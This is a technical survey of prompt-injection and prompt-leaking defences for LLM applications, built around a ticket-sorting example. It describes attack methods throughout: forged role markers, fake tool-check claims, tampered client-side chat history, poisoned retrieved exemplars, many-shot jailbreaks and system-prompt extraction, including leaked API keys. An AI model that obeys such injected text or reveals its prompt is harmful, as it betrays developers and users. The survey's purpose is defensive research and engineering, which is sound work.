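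All these defences look much weaker once the attacker can adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested spotlighting and sandwiching on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and banking. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An automated search that kept revising its attacks beat both defences more than 95% of the time. Human attackers also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. A developer who tests datamarking on a stock list of attacks will therefore get an excellent score but learn little about how well it would resist a customer who keeps trying new ones.

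### Role markers and typed variables

Removing role markers from outside text prevents a different trick, in which the text contains the markers that end one message and begin another. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) measured how much these markers help an attacker on Llama-7B, an early open model. An injected instruction worked 6% of the time on its own, and 96% of the time when the text used the application's markers to add a fake answer to the developer's task and then present the instruction as a new request.

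Their filter deletes markers repeatedly until none remain, because deleting one can join the text on either side into a new one. But the filter only catches exact matches. Markers with a letter or symbol changed were nearly as effective against an ordinary model, so the researchers had to train the model as well.

On a hosted service, the provider's software normally handles reserved markers. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) expect any well-written library to stop text from breaking out of its message, though the text can still contain imitation markers that the model treats as real. A developer who sends the prompt as a single string doesn't get this protection for headings inside it, because the library treats them as ordinary text.

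Rashidi (2026) tested this case in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*. Handlebars is a popular template language in which a developer writes fixed text with slots for the user's data. By default, it escapes characters with a special meaning on web pages, such as angle brackets. Escaping breaks any role marker built entirely from angle brackets, but it doesn't change Markdown headings or labels made of a word and a colon.

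The choice of model mattered far more than escaping in Rashidi's 5,760 trials on four models, which included support tickets among the untrusted inputs. When the injection tried to replace the task, escaping lowered its success rate on GPT-4o mini from 68% to 54%. The rate fell from 56% to 12% with markers in the style of Llama 3, but stayed at 100% with word-and-colon labels. The injection succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, with or without escaping, and never succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5.

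Some filters relabel suspicious text instead of deleting it. The one in *enclawed* (2026), a framework for securing AI assistants, removes invisible characters and puts a visible tag in front of any line that begins with a role name, so that the model treats the line as quoted text. The paper doesn't claim complete protection.

Outsiders can also forge the boundaries between pieces of data. Suppose the application sends the ticket in a record with the customer's name and plan. Ticket text with well-placed quotation marks and brackets may look to the model like another field, perhaps one giving the customer a better plan. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested such attacks on structured records and web pages, and tried both removing quotes and brackets from untrusted fields and randomising the delimiters as defences. In a ticket sorter, removing quotes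 and brackets could damage tickets that contain error messages or code.

Validation works best for short values. Suppose the developer adds the customer's plan and invoice number to the system message to help with sorting. If the app copies the plan from a form without checking it, the customer can write a sentence there and give it the same authority as the developer's instructions. The code should accept only one of the company's plan names and, for the invoice number, only digits up to a fixed length. Include Security likewise prefers lists of what is allowed to lists of what is forbidden, because models can read text in many encodings, which makes a filter for forbidden words easy to get around.

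Validation offers little protection for the ticket, which has to be free text, or for names, which vary too much for a strict rule. A value can also pass validation and still be false. A customer on the free plan can claim to be on the most expensive one, so the server should look up the plan instead of asking the customer. Server prompt templates, which a later section covers, make such checks easier because the app sends only the values.

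### Testing tool messages as a quarantine

Providers rank tool messages lowest, so putting all untrusted text in a tool message looks like an easy improvement. Gros and Gleave (2026) of FAR.AI expected this to work, and in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* they tested it on models that judge other models' answers. Much like the ticket sorter, these judges take untrusted text and return a short verdict.

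The judge had three tasks. In the first, it marked an answer to a school mathematics problem correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. In the second, it rated an answer from 1 to 10, and the attack succeeded if the rating was 5 or more. In the third, it compared two answers, and the attack succeeded if the judge chose the attacker's answer over a real one from OpenAI's o3-mini.

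The researchers tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3.5-Flash and Qwen3-8B, each with five prompt layouts. Three were the assemblies described above. The other two were the layout with system and user messages and the tool layout, each with an added warning that the answer was untrusted and might try to manipulate the verdict. Both had the warning in the system message, and the tool layout also had one in the tool's description.

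The researchers automated the attacks so that every layout was tested equally hard. An attacking model wrote a text, saw how often it fooled the judge on 20 items and a few of the judge's replies, and revised it, for seven rounds in all. Three attacking models each ran this search six times, which gave 18 searches for every combination of task, model and layout. The researchers then tried the best text from each search on 60 new items.

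The tool message didn't broadly help. Of 60 comparisons between a layout with a tool message and one without, 29 showed clearly more successful attacks with the tool message, one showed clearly fewer, and 30 were inconclusive. Mathematics grading had the worst results, with 17 of 21 comparisons going against the tool message. GPT-5.4's results on that task were:

| Layout | Average attack success | Upper quartile of the 18 searches |
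|---|---|---|
| One user message | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| System and user messages | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Tool message | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| System and user messages, with a warning | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Tool message, with warnings | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The upper quartile matters more for security because a real attacker can keep trying and use whatever works best. By that measure, the warning in the system message stopped the attacks on GPT-5.4 when the answer was in a user message, but hardly helped when the answer was in a tool message.

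The warning was less reliable on other models. Across all models and tasks, it clearly helped in 7 of 42 comparisons and clearly hurt in 3. On mathematics grading, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma were safest with a tool message and warnings. The table also doesn't show that separate messages are safer than one string. Six of the seven models had a higher average with separate messages on this task, though the searches varied so much that the difference may mean little.

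In the rating task, the program that read the judge's output took the first number in brackets as the rating, so an attack could succeed by getting the judge to quote a 10 before it gave its own low rating. When the researchers made the program read the last number and repeated the searches, most success rates fell sharply, but 11 of 18 comparisons still went clearly against the tool message. They left out Haiku 4.5, which often wrote its rating in the wrong format. In the third task, attacks rarely worked on any model except Qwen3-8B. Gros and Gleave suggest this was because the attacker didn't know whether its answer would come first or second.

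They think models may trust tool messages because, in training, a search result or a program's output is usually more reliable than a user's claim. Many of the successful attacks stated that the answer had already passed a check, as a tool might report. A role therefore has to convey both where text came from and how far to trust it, and for tools these often conflict. Ye and colleagues instead attribute the success of text in a tool message to its sounding like a user, but both explanations could be true of different attacks.

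The study has important limits. The attacks were static: each text had to work on every question, so an attacker who tailors the text to each question might produce a different pattern. Most of the models also ran with default settings and little or no reasoning. When the researchers replayed the mathematics attacks on GPT-5.4 mini with medium reasoning, the success rate fell from 0.97 to 0.27 with a tool message and from 0.75 to 0.25 with system and user messages, which almost closed the gap between the two setups. But the attackers could not search for new attacks under that setting. The tool calls were also artificial, and a model might treat the output of a real tool differently.

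For the ticket sorter, these results favour leaving the ticket in a user message, adding a warning to the system message, and testing that combination on the model in use. They are less informative about the linked page, which the application does fetch with a tool.

### Training a model to keep data separate

StruQ trains the model not to follow instructions that appear in the data. The application sends the instructions and the data separately, and software in front of the model joins them with reserved tokens, after removing any copies of those tokens from the data. The training set mixes ordinary examples with examples that have a second instruction in the data, paired with answers that don't follow it. After this training, no handwritten attack on Llama-7B succeeded more than 2% of the time, and the quality of the answers didn't suffer. An automated search still succeeded 9% of the time,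 and a method that uses the model's gradients succeeded 58% of the time.

*SecAlign* (2024) builds on this by showing the model two answers to each injected input: a good one that does the developer's task and a bad one that obeys the injection. Training increases the following quantity:

log [*p*(good | injected) / *p*₀(good | injected)] − log [*p*(bad | injected) / *p*₀(bad | injected)]

Here *p* is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and *p*₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. The model learns to prefer the good answer without moving too far from its original behaviour.

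Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that SecAlign made larger models much worse at ordinary work with tools. Its training examples always had the injection at the end, so the models learned to ignore the last instruction, even when it was the user's real request. When asked to read a file, one model replied with an empty message. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links similar shortcuts to refusals of harmless requests. SecAlign's 2025 successor, Meta-SecAlign, puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data and uses the original model's answers as examples. Changing the injections' position raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%.

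Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, found that Meta-SecAlign gave almost no protection against an attacker who adapts. They blame both the weak attacks in its training and the quantity above, which keeps the model close to the original model's behaviour on injected inputs, where the original is insecure. SecPO replaces *p*₀(good | injected) and *p*₀(bad | injected) with the original model's probabilities for the same answers when the input has no injection. It also trains on much stronger attacks, each the best of 240 attempts against the model as it learns. The researchers compared the methods on Qwen3.6-27B, reusing attacks they had generated while training a smaller model:

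| Defence | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive attempts per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO | 0.0% | 8.8% |

It scored 90.7% on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 89.7% for the undefended model. The results are strong evidence that training can help against attackers who adapt, although the adaptive test had only 80 cases and the researchers don't consider prompt injection solved. The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. Other groups are working on the same problem. *LocalAlign* (2026), for example, trains on injections close to the intended task.

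A developer on a hosted API usually can't apply these methods, because they require access to the model's weights. Meta-SecAlign and SecPO also add an "input" role to the chat template for untrusted data, and a hosted service accepts only the roles its provider has defined. The developer's company has to either rely on the provider's own hierarchy training or run an open model itself. The SecPO researchers have released their model, and a compressed version runs on a single graphics card with 32 GB of memory. That could suit the ticket sorter, which could put the whole ticket in the input role because it never needs to take instructions from a customer.

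### Conversation history that the client can change

Even a model that ignores instructions in new data can act on them later, once they are in the conversation history. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-70B on injections designed to take effect after a later message. The model obeyed none of them on the turn they arrived, but 11.8% of the attacks succeeded on the next turn, when the malicious instruction was in the history and the user had sent a harmless message.

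The history is even less trustworthy if the user's device stores it. Suppose the company turns the ticket sorter into a chat where customers can ask about their tickets. The app keeps the conversation on the phone and sends all of it to the company's server with each new message. The customer controls the phone, so they can change any earlier turn before sending it, including the assistant's. They could make the assistant appear to have agreed that all their tickets are urgent.

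The model can't detect an altered assistant turn, because it keeps nothing between calls. The provider may not reject it either, since some providers let developers write assistant messages themselves, as Gros and Gleave did for their mock tool calls. A filter for forged markers would find nothing to remove, because the altered turn has a real assistant marker, unlike the fake answers in the StruQ tests, which were only text inside the data.

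The simplest fix is to keep the history on the server. The app then sends only the new message and a conversation ID. The server checks that the conversation belongs to this customer, loads the earlier turns from its own records and adds the new message as a user message.

A server that doesn't store conversations can sign them instead. After each answer, it computes a code from the whole conversation with a secret key and sends the code to the app along with the history. When the history comes back, the server recomputes the code and rejects the request if the two differ. The code has to cover the roles and order of all the messages as well as their text. If the server signed each message separately, the customer could leave some out or rearrange them. A customer can also resend an older signed version to retry from an earlier point, and the server can prevent this only by keeping some record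 of the latest turn.

Both methods show that the history is unaltered, but the customer's messages and any web pages in it are still untrusted. The server should also supply the system message and the exemplars itself. The ticket sorter's exemplars, messages 2 to 7, look exactly like earlier turns of a conversation, so a server that accepts any history from the app will also accept altered exemplars.

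## How few-shot exemplars change the risk

If the server supplies the exemplars, customers can't rewrite them. But even unaltered exemplars affect how the model treats the next ticket, because the model infers its task from them. They can make an attack harder or easier, depending on what they show and who wrote them.

### How exemplars tell a model its task

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. One common account treats it as Bayesian inference, in which the model starts with some expectation about the task and each exemplar shifts it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, write it like this:

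P(θ | F) ∝ P(θ) ∏ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

Here θ is a possible task, F is the set of exemplars, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of one exemplar. P(θ) is the probability of the task before accounting for the exemplars, and the product measures how well the task predicts their outputs.

Suppose a model initially assigns equal probability to two tasks, sorting tickets by subject and naming one of the three queues at random. Sorting by subject would always give the output in each exemplar, and a random choice would give it one time in three, so each exemplar triples the odds in favour of sorting. After three exemplars the odds are 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

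By the same arithmetic, the ticket sorter's exemplars don't teach the model whether to obey a customer who demands "urgent". The task could be to sort every ticket by subject, or to sort by subject unless the ticket asks for a particular queue and then use that queue. None of the three sample tickets asks for a queue, so both tasks predict the same outputs, and the exemplars multiply the odds between them by 1. Only an exemplar in which a ticket asks for the wrong queue and gets the right one would help.

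Experiments support the idea that exemplars matter to the extent that they rule out other tasks. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested models on pairs such as a country and a sport. Some exemplars fitted several possible rules, and others fitted only one. Models were more accurate with exemplars that fitted only one rule, and the gap generally grew as the number of exemplars increased from two to eight.

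The formula is still a simplification. Its multiplication gives the same result whatever order the exemplars are in, but *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that reordering them can substantially change a model's answers. The paper also describes a rival theory, in which the network runs something like a learning algorithm on the exemplars.

### Role prompts and task prompts

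Wang and colleagues at Peking University studied how exemplars interact with system messages meant to stop jailbreaks. They compared a role prompt, which told the model it was a safe and harmless assistant, with a task prompt, which told it its task was to give safe responses. Both prompts also told the model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers extended each prompt with either three ordinary questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France, or three harmful requests and refusals.

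The test questions came from four safety benchmarks. AdvBench, HarmBench and SG-Bench contributed 520, 300 and 1,442 items, and XSTest added 450 that test whether a model refuses too much. The researchers combined every item with six known jailbreak methods, including role play, poetry and pressure to begin the answer by agreeing. Another model then judged whether each response was safe. On AdvBench, this gave 3,120 attacks and the following percentages of safe responses:

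| Model | No defence | Role prompt | Role, ordinary exemplars | Role, refusals | Task prompt | Task, ordinary exemplars | Task, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
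| Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode | 52.0 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

Wang and colleagues report that adding ordinary exemplars to role prompts raised the safety rate by an average of 2.0 points, while adding them to task prompts lowered it by an average of 6.6. The largest drop, 21.2 points, left Qwen-7B-Chat less safe than it had been with no defence.

However, the drop of 6.6 points is an average over all five models, while the gain of 2.0 matches the average for just the three that improved. Over all five, the gain with role prompts is 0.1 points. Over all four benchmarks, ordinary exemplars lowered the safety rate by 0.6 points with role prompts and 3.0 with task prompts, but both drops are smaller than their standard deviations (3.1 and 7.6).

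Exemplars did not always weaken task prompts. With ordinary exemplars, Qwen3-8B became safer on AdvBench, and its safety rate on HarmBench rose from 84.8% to 93.2%. In reasoning mode, the same model became less safe on AdvBench with every combination. The study shows that exemplars can badly weaken a task prompt on some models, but it provides only weak evidence that they strengthen role prompts.

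The researchers explain each half of the split separately. They propose that exemplars of a well-behaved assistant reinforce a role, as in the Bayesian formula, but that exemplars added to a task prompt draw attention away from the instruction. A model uses attention to weigh earlier tokens, and the weights add up to 1. If the instruction has L₀ tokens and the exemplars have L_F, the instruction's share is roughly L₀ / (L₀ + L_F). A 30-token instruction followed by 90 tokens of exemplars would keep a quarter of the attention.

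That expression does not depend on whether the instruction states a role or a task. The role prompt has 22 words, the task prompt has 26, and both come before the exemplars in the researchers' definition, so dilution should weaken the role prompt at least as much as the task prompt. The Bayesian argument also applies to both, since three refusals are evidence of a cautious assistant under either prompt. Yet with task prompts, refusals lowered the safety rate by 8.7 points on average.

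Wang and colleagues call their explanations hypotheses and suggest measuring attention to check them. They used only one wording for each prompt, so the wording might have caused the difference. A better test would use several wordings and replace the exemplars with neutral text of the same length.

The study measured jailbreaks, not prompt injection. Its judge scored responses only on whether they were harmful, so it would not penalize the ticket sorter for putting every invoice in the urgent queue. Message 1 of the sorter states a task, but these results are not a good reason to delete the exemplars. The developer should compare the sorter with and without them, using tickets that contain injections.

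### Exemplars that show an injection failing

Tests on injection have mostly used exemplars in which outside text contains an instruction and the reply ignores it. In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested such exemplars on BIPIA, which they describe as the first benchmark for indirect injection. They combined the exemplars with a reminder not to follow instructions in outside text.

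Few-shot exemplars lowered the attack success rate from 31.0% to 24.1% on GPT-4 and from 26.2% to 18.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On Vicuna-13B, a small open model, the rate rose from 15.3% to 16.6%, and on questions about emails it nearly doubled, from 12.4% to 23.5%. A different defence, which put the outside text in an earlier turn and the user's instruction in the latest one, did better on all four models in the study and lowered GPT-4's rate to 20.6%.

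Hines and colleagues found a much larger effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the attack success rate fell below 5% after they added a few exemplars to the system message. They warned against relying on exemplars, which can only show attacks that the developer already knows about. It was also hard to keep the exemplars separate from the test. One exemplar showed a command to drop the task and say a single word, as the test attacks did.

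Yang, Ci and Shou (2025), in *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents*, tested such exemplars against unfamiliar attacks. Their agents used websites through screenshots, some of which contained pop-ups telling the agent to click. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 58.3% of the time with no defence, 53.8% with an instruction to ignore pop-ups, and 5.1% with exemplars. Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 showed similar drops. The researchers included exemplars of harmless screens so that the agent wouldn't treat those as attacks too, and it completed slightly more tasks than before when there was no attack.

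The rate was 0.3% when the exemplars resembled the test pop-ups and 6.4% when they looked different or used a different trick, so the agent had learned something more general than the appearance of one pop-up. A single defensive exemplar lowered the rate to 2.2%. Part of the benefit probably comes from reasoning, because every exemplar included a written check for risks before the agent planned its next action. The rate rose from 0.3% to 5.7% when the agent planned first and checked afterwards.

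The pop-ups in that study didn't adapt to the defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports Google's tests of exemplars against attackers who could adapt. The attacker's text tried to make Gemini 2.0 send out a user's passport number. Before the model retrieved that text, the prompt described prompt injection and gave examples. Attacks built for an undefended model succeeded 34.4% to 67.6% of the time, depending on the search method, and attacks built against the exemplars succeeded 59.8% to 98.4% of the time.

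Google also varied the number and position of the exemplars on Gemini 1.5 Flash, using fixed attacks hidden in emails:

| What the researchers added | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.4% |
| A description of prompt injection, in the system instructions | 98.2% |
| One exemplar of an attack working and one of an attack failing, in the system instructions | 89.6% |
| Four of each, in the system instructions | 91.6% |
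| Four exemplars of attacks working, in the system instructions | 95.8% |
| The description, after the retrieved email | 63.4% |
| One exemplar of an attack failing, after the retrieved email | 19.8% |

Position made the biggest difference. Four exemplars of each kind did no better than one of each, contrary to what the Bayesian formula would suggest. Placing the material after the email gave a good result against attacks, but it lowered the quality score for summaries of ordinary emails from 0.29 to between 0.12 and 0.20. The model also matters. On the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, exemplars cut the success rate of the same type of attack from 98.2% to 14.6%.

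Google tested a plain warning not to reveal private information, placed after the email, on Gemini 2.0, and adaptive attacks succeeded at most 10.8% of the time. It didn't report results for exemplars in that position against an adaptive attacker. A developer who wants to protect one specific thing may therefore get more from a warning after the email than from exemplars.

*Semantics as a Shield* (2025) covers the closest published case to the ticket sorter, testing models that label the sentiment of a text while an injection tries to change the label. Adding ordinary exemplars raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy under attack from 82.5% to 89.0%, though the paper notes that exemplars can also lower it. Without results for the same exemplars on clean text, it's impossible to tell whether the model resisted the injections better or simply became better at judging sentiment.

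Exemplars can instead go to a separate model that checks incoming text for injections. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), three exemplars raised the share of indirect injections that Llama-3.1-8B detected from 11.0% to 46.0%, and raised false alarms on harmless text from 1.4% to 3.5%. When told to act as a security analyst, the model detected 93.0% of the injections but also flagged 18.9% of harmless text, including nine in ten of the ordinary emails in one dataset.

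There is little evidence on current models. These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and recent benchmarks test other defences. Nguyen and colleagues include no exemplars in the defence prompts they list, and *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares five defences, none of which uses exemplars. That paper also shows why the old percentages are a poor guide. A recent model with no defence resisted every attack in a selection from existing tests, but 17.5% of newly generated attacks succeeded. Exemplars couldn't have reduced the success rate of the existing attacks, which was already zero, and nobody knows how they would affect the new ones.

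### System message or separate turns

The ticket sorter's exemplars are separate turns, but they could also go inside the system message, the usual place according to OpenAI. There, they would have the same rank as the developer's instructions. As separate turns, the sample tickets are user messages and rank no higher than the customer's real ticket. The sample answers are assistant messages, which OpenAI's order of priority doesn't place above user messages. An exemplar that shows the model ignoring a customer's demand might therefore influence the model more in the system message. The experiments don't settle this, because Hines and colleagues put their exemplars only in the system message, and Yang and colleagues put theirs only in the conversation history. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) compares the beginning and end of both the system prompt and the user message, but it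 doesn't cover separate turns or attacks.

Separate turns have another disadvantage once the sorter becomes a chat. The chat template gives invented and real exchanges the same role markers, so the model can mistake an exemplar for something the customer said earlier. If a customer writes "it's still not working" about an export button, the message might end up in the urgent queue because the third exemplar, in which forty staff couldn't log in, looks like that customer's earlier report. In the system message, the developer can put the exemplars under a heading that says they are examples and not part of the conversation. The model may still confuse them with real turns somewhat, if Ye and colleagues are right that it identifies the source of a text largely by its style.

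In a chat, the system message is the safer place for exemplars that the developer wrote. It is the wrong place for exemplars taken from customers' tickets, because that would give text from strangers the developer's authority.

### Exemplars chosen at run time

Many applications retrieve exemplars for each request from a collection of past cases, putting the few most similar to the new input in the prompt. Jain, Reps and colleagues (2025) compared this method with fixed exemplars in *Exemplar-Derived Soft Prompts for Efficient and Effective Domain Adaptation*. On a test of whether molecules are toxic in clinical trials, retrieval raised the score of the small model Qwen3-4B from 9.7 to 44.2. On an exam covering 14 disciplines, the score rose only from 36.8 to 38.2.

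A support team could expect some benefit from this too, since a new ticket about exports would come with three earlier tickets about exports. But it changes who can write the prompt. Fixed exemplars are part of the code, where the developer reviews them, tests them and can see who changed them. If the sorter retrieves exemplars from its own logs, every customer who files a ticket may be writing part of a later customer's prompt. (It also puts one customer's words where another might extract them, a problem for the next section.)

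The Bayesian example gives a rough idea of the danger. Suppose the odds of the right task start even, and that each honest exemplar triples them while each malicious one divides them by three. Three honest exemplars give odds of 27 to 1. Replacing one of them with a malicious exemplar lowers the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, and replacing all three lowers them to 1 to 27. Retrieval makes three malicious exemplars more likely than it sounds, because it selects the tickets most like the new one, and someone who files several similar tickets can supply all three.

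Logs carry a further risk if the application saves the model's own answers as the correct labels. An invoice containing an injection that once got it into the urgent queue would then become an exemplar of an urgent invoice. User feedback has the same weakness when anyone can approve an answer.

Researchers have studied manipulated exemplars since at least 2023. Qiu and colleagues cite work showing that small malicious changes to exemplars can substantially alter a model's predictions, and later work in which attackers used exemplars to take control of the output. They also cite evidence that larger models are better at learning new labels from exemplars. That ability helps developers with unusual tasks, but it would also help an attacker who had planted wrong labels.

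Their own experiments show that exemplars can do harm even when every label is correct. They gave models 32 sentences labelled positive or negative as exemplars, and edited between a quarter and all of them. An edit might change "I can say" to "I can't say" and switch the label to match. Accuracy on ordinary sentences dropped, in some cases below the level with no exemplars. In a separate control, the researchers replaced exemplars with neutral facts unrelated to sentiment, which helped them distinguish the effect of misleading evidence from confusion about the task.

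Qiu and colleagues explain the result by saying that a model learns from exemplars what inputs to expect and which features matter, as well as how inputs relate to outputs. If many exemplars contain a negation that reverses the meaning, the model may start reversing the meaning of sentences without one. The researchers measure an exemplar's usefulness as the error rate without it minus the error rate with it. This can be negative even for a correct exemplar, which means that including it increases the error rate. The effect was strongest for smaller models and harder tasks.

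For the ticket sorter, then, checking the labels of retrieved tickets isn't enough. It is safest to retrieve from a fixed collection that staff have written or rewritten and labeled themselves. The sorter can still retrieve the most relevant exemplars, but customers can't add to the collection. If the company still wants to use real tickets, it should have staff approve each one before it enters the collection, limit how many come from the same customer, and apply the filters for untrusted text described earlier. It should also rerun its injection tests whenever the collection changes, as it would after a code change.

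### Many-shot jailbreaking

Attackers can also supply exemplars. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that filling a long prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests could gradually override a model's safety training. The attack, called many-shot jailbreaking, succeeded more often as the number of examples grew. It became practical when models began to accept very long prompts.

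The Bayesian formula suggests why the number of examples matters so much. Suppose that training has made a model favour refusing by odds of a million to one, and that each example raises the odds of complying by only 10%. About 145 examples would make the odds even. Real examples aren't independent and vary in their effect, but this simplified case illustrates how many weak examples can together overcome a strong tendency to refuse.

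Anthropic found that further training against the attack mostly increased the number of examples an attacker needed. Checking and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked much better. Other researchers used the same method for defense and showed that exemplars of refusals make a model less likely to produce harmful responses, which is the idea behind Google's test of exemplars against injection. A later version of the attack succeeded against defended models by including tokens from the chat template, which is another reason to remove role markers from outside text.

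The ticket sorter can reduce this risk by limiting ticket length, since a real complaint rarely needs more than a few hundred words. The limit wouldn't stop an attacker who needs only one imitation exchange, like the fake answers in the StruQ tests.

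## How system messages and exemplars leak through the model's answers

Someone who wants the text of a prompt can try to get the model to repeat it. Every request to the ticket sorter includes the whole system message and all three exemplars, and language models can easily copy text from their input. The developer can tell the model to keep the prompt secret, but this only adds an instruction to the same sequence, and the model may give more weight to the customer's request.

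To extract a prompt, some attackers ask the model for it, either openly or by disguising the request as a different task, and may spread the request over several turns. Others collect the application's ordinary answers and work out a prompt that would produce them. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes both approaches.

### Leaks from 1,200 applications

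In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often extraction works on publicly available applications. They tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They used an automated system to send each application a set of known extraction queries, repeating every query until it had been sent ten times, because a query that fails once may succeed later.

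The researchers didn't have the true prompts, so they asked developers to confirm suspected leaks where they could contact them. Otherwise, they counted a suspected leak only if the same content came back in at least 7 of the 10 runs and two researchers, reading the logs separately, both judged it to be the prompt. By these rules, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, with rates from 81.0% to 93.5% depending on the platform. In *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a higher rate of 98.8% among 10,000 custom versions of ChatGPT.

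Consistency is weaker evidence than a comparison with the true prompt, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, also judged extraction from 41 commercial models by consistency, and counted all 41 as successes. Yet 11 of the models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one. Only 2% of the extracted prompts were word for word, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and harmless.

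The same objection is weaker against the study of 1,200 applications, because a model could easily invent a generic guideline ten times but is unlikely to invent the same phone number or detailed set of rules each time. In tests where they knew the true prompt, Zheng and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and accuracy. The leak rates are probably about right for how many applications reveal the content of their prompts, but they don't measure how many reveal the exact wording.

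About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions to keep the prompt secret. To judge how much such instructions help, we would also need to know how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had them. More directly, Wei and colleagues found that basic attacks worked on 77.5% of the custom GPTs that had a defence. Longer defences resisted better, especially if they included exemplars of extraction attempts and specified how to refuse.

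Every leaked prompt in the larger platform study revealed how the application worked. Workflow details, such as which tools the application calls, appeared in 5.1% of them, private documents in 4.7%, and the developer's personal details, including home addresses, in 2.9%. Access secrets such as API keys appeared in 1.6%, or about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had put the key for a mapping service into the system message so that the model could plan routes. Anyone who extracted that prompt could use the mapping service at the developer's expense.

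Yang and colleagues reported the leaks to all six platforms. Alibaba and Baidu rated them medium-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI's public policy is that problems with a model's behaviour don't suit a bug bounty because they can't be fixed one by one.

### What current models reveal

The platform study doesn't show which models leak, but *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested models directly. It covered the 363 text models available in October 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to models from many companies. The researchers put a random 16-character code in the system message and told each model never to reveal it, even through translation, poetry or riddles. An AI agent guided by a researcher then tried to get the code.

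The attack succeeded on 296 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and failed on 50. Another 17 could not be included. More than half of the successes involved a language other than English, although the instructions explicitly ruled out translation.

A success here means the model produced the exact code at least once, possibly after many attempts, so the result is weak evidence of how often a casual attacker would succeed. The code also had no meaning, and a model might be less likely to reveal a credit card number. The catalogue includes many small models and models tuned for role play, which few companies would use to sort tickets.

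Better-known models also leak their prompts when they have no instructions against it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested prompts that contained three secrets and no added defence. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each leaked the whole prompt within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took much longer and, over 300 rounds, leaked all three secrets but not the rest of the prompt. Each model was attacked by a copy of itself, so Claude's better result could partly reflect a weaker attacker.

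Zheng and colleagues measured what a secrecy instruction adds. They gave four models known system messages and scored how similar the extracted text was in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match:

| Model | No defence | Told not to reveal the prompt | Given a detailed list of attack types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
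| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |

The simple instruction lowered the average by only 6%, and the detailed list by 18%. It's hard to tell from these scores how many rules were revealed. Li and colleagues show that similarity can mislead, using the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. On one common measure, a version telling the agent to *refuse* scored 96.7 out of 100, while a correct version in a different format scored 86.5.

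Longer reasoning helps a model resist attempts to extract a secret from its prompt, provided the application hides that reasoning from users. When Wu and colleagues raised QwQ-32B's reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of extraction attempts it resisted rose from about 60% to 80%. But the secret often appears in a model's reasoning about whether to reveal it. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving the secret away, 100 visible tokens would leak it about 1% of the time and 16,000 about 80% of the time.

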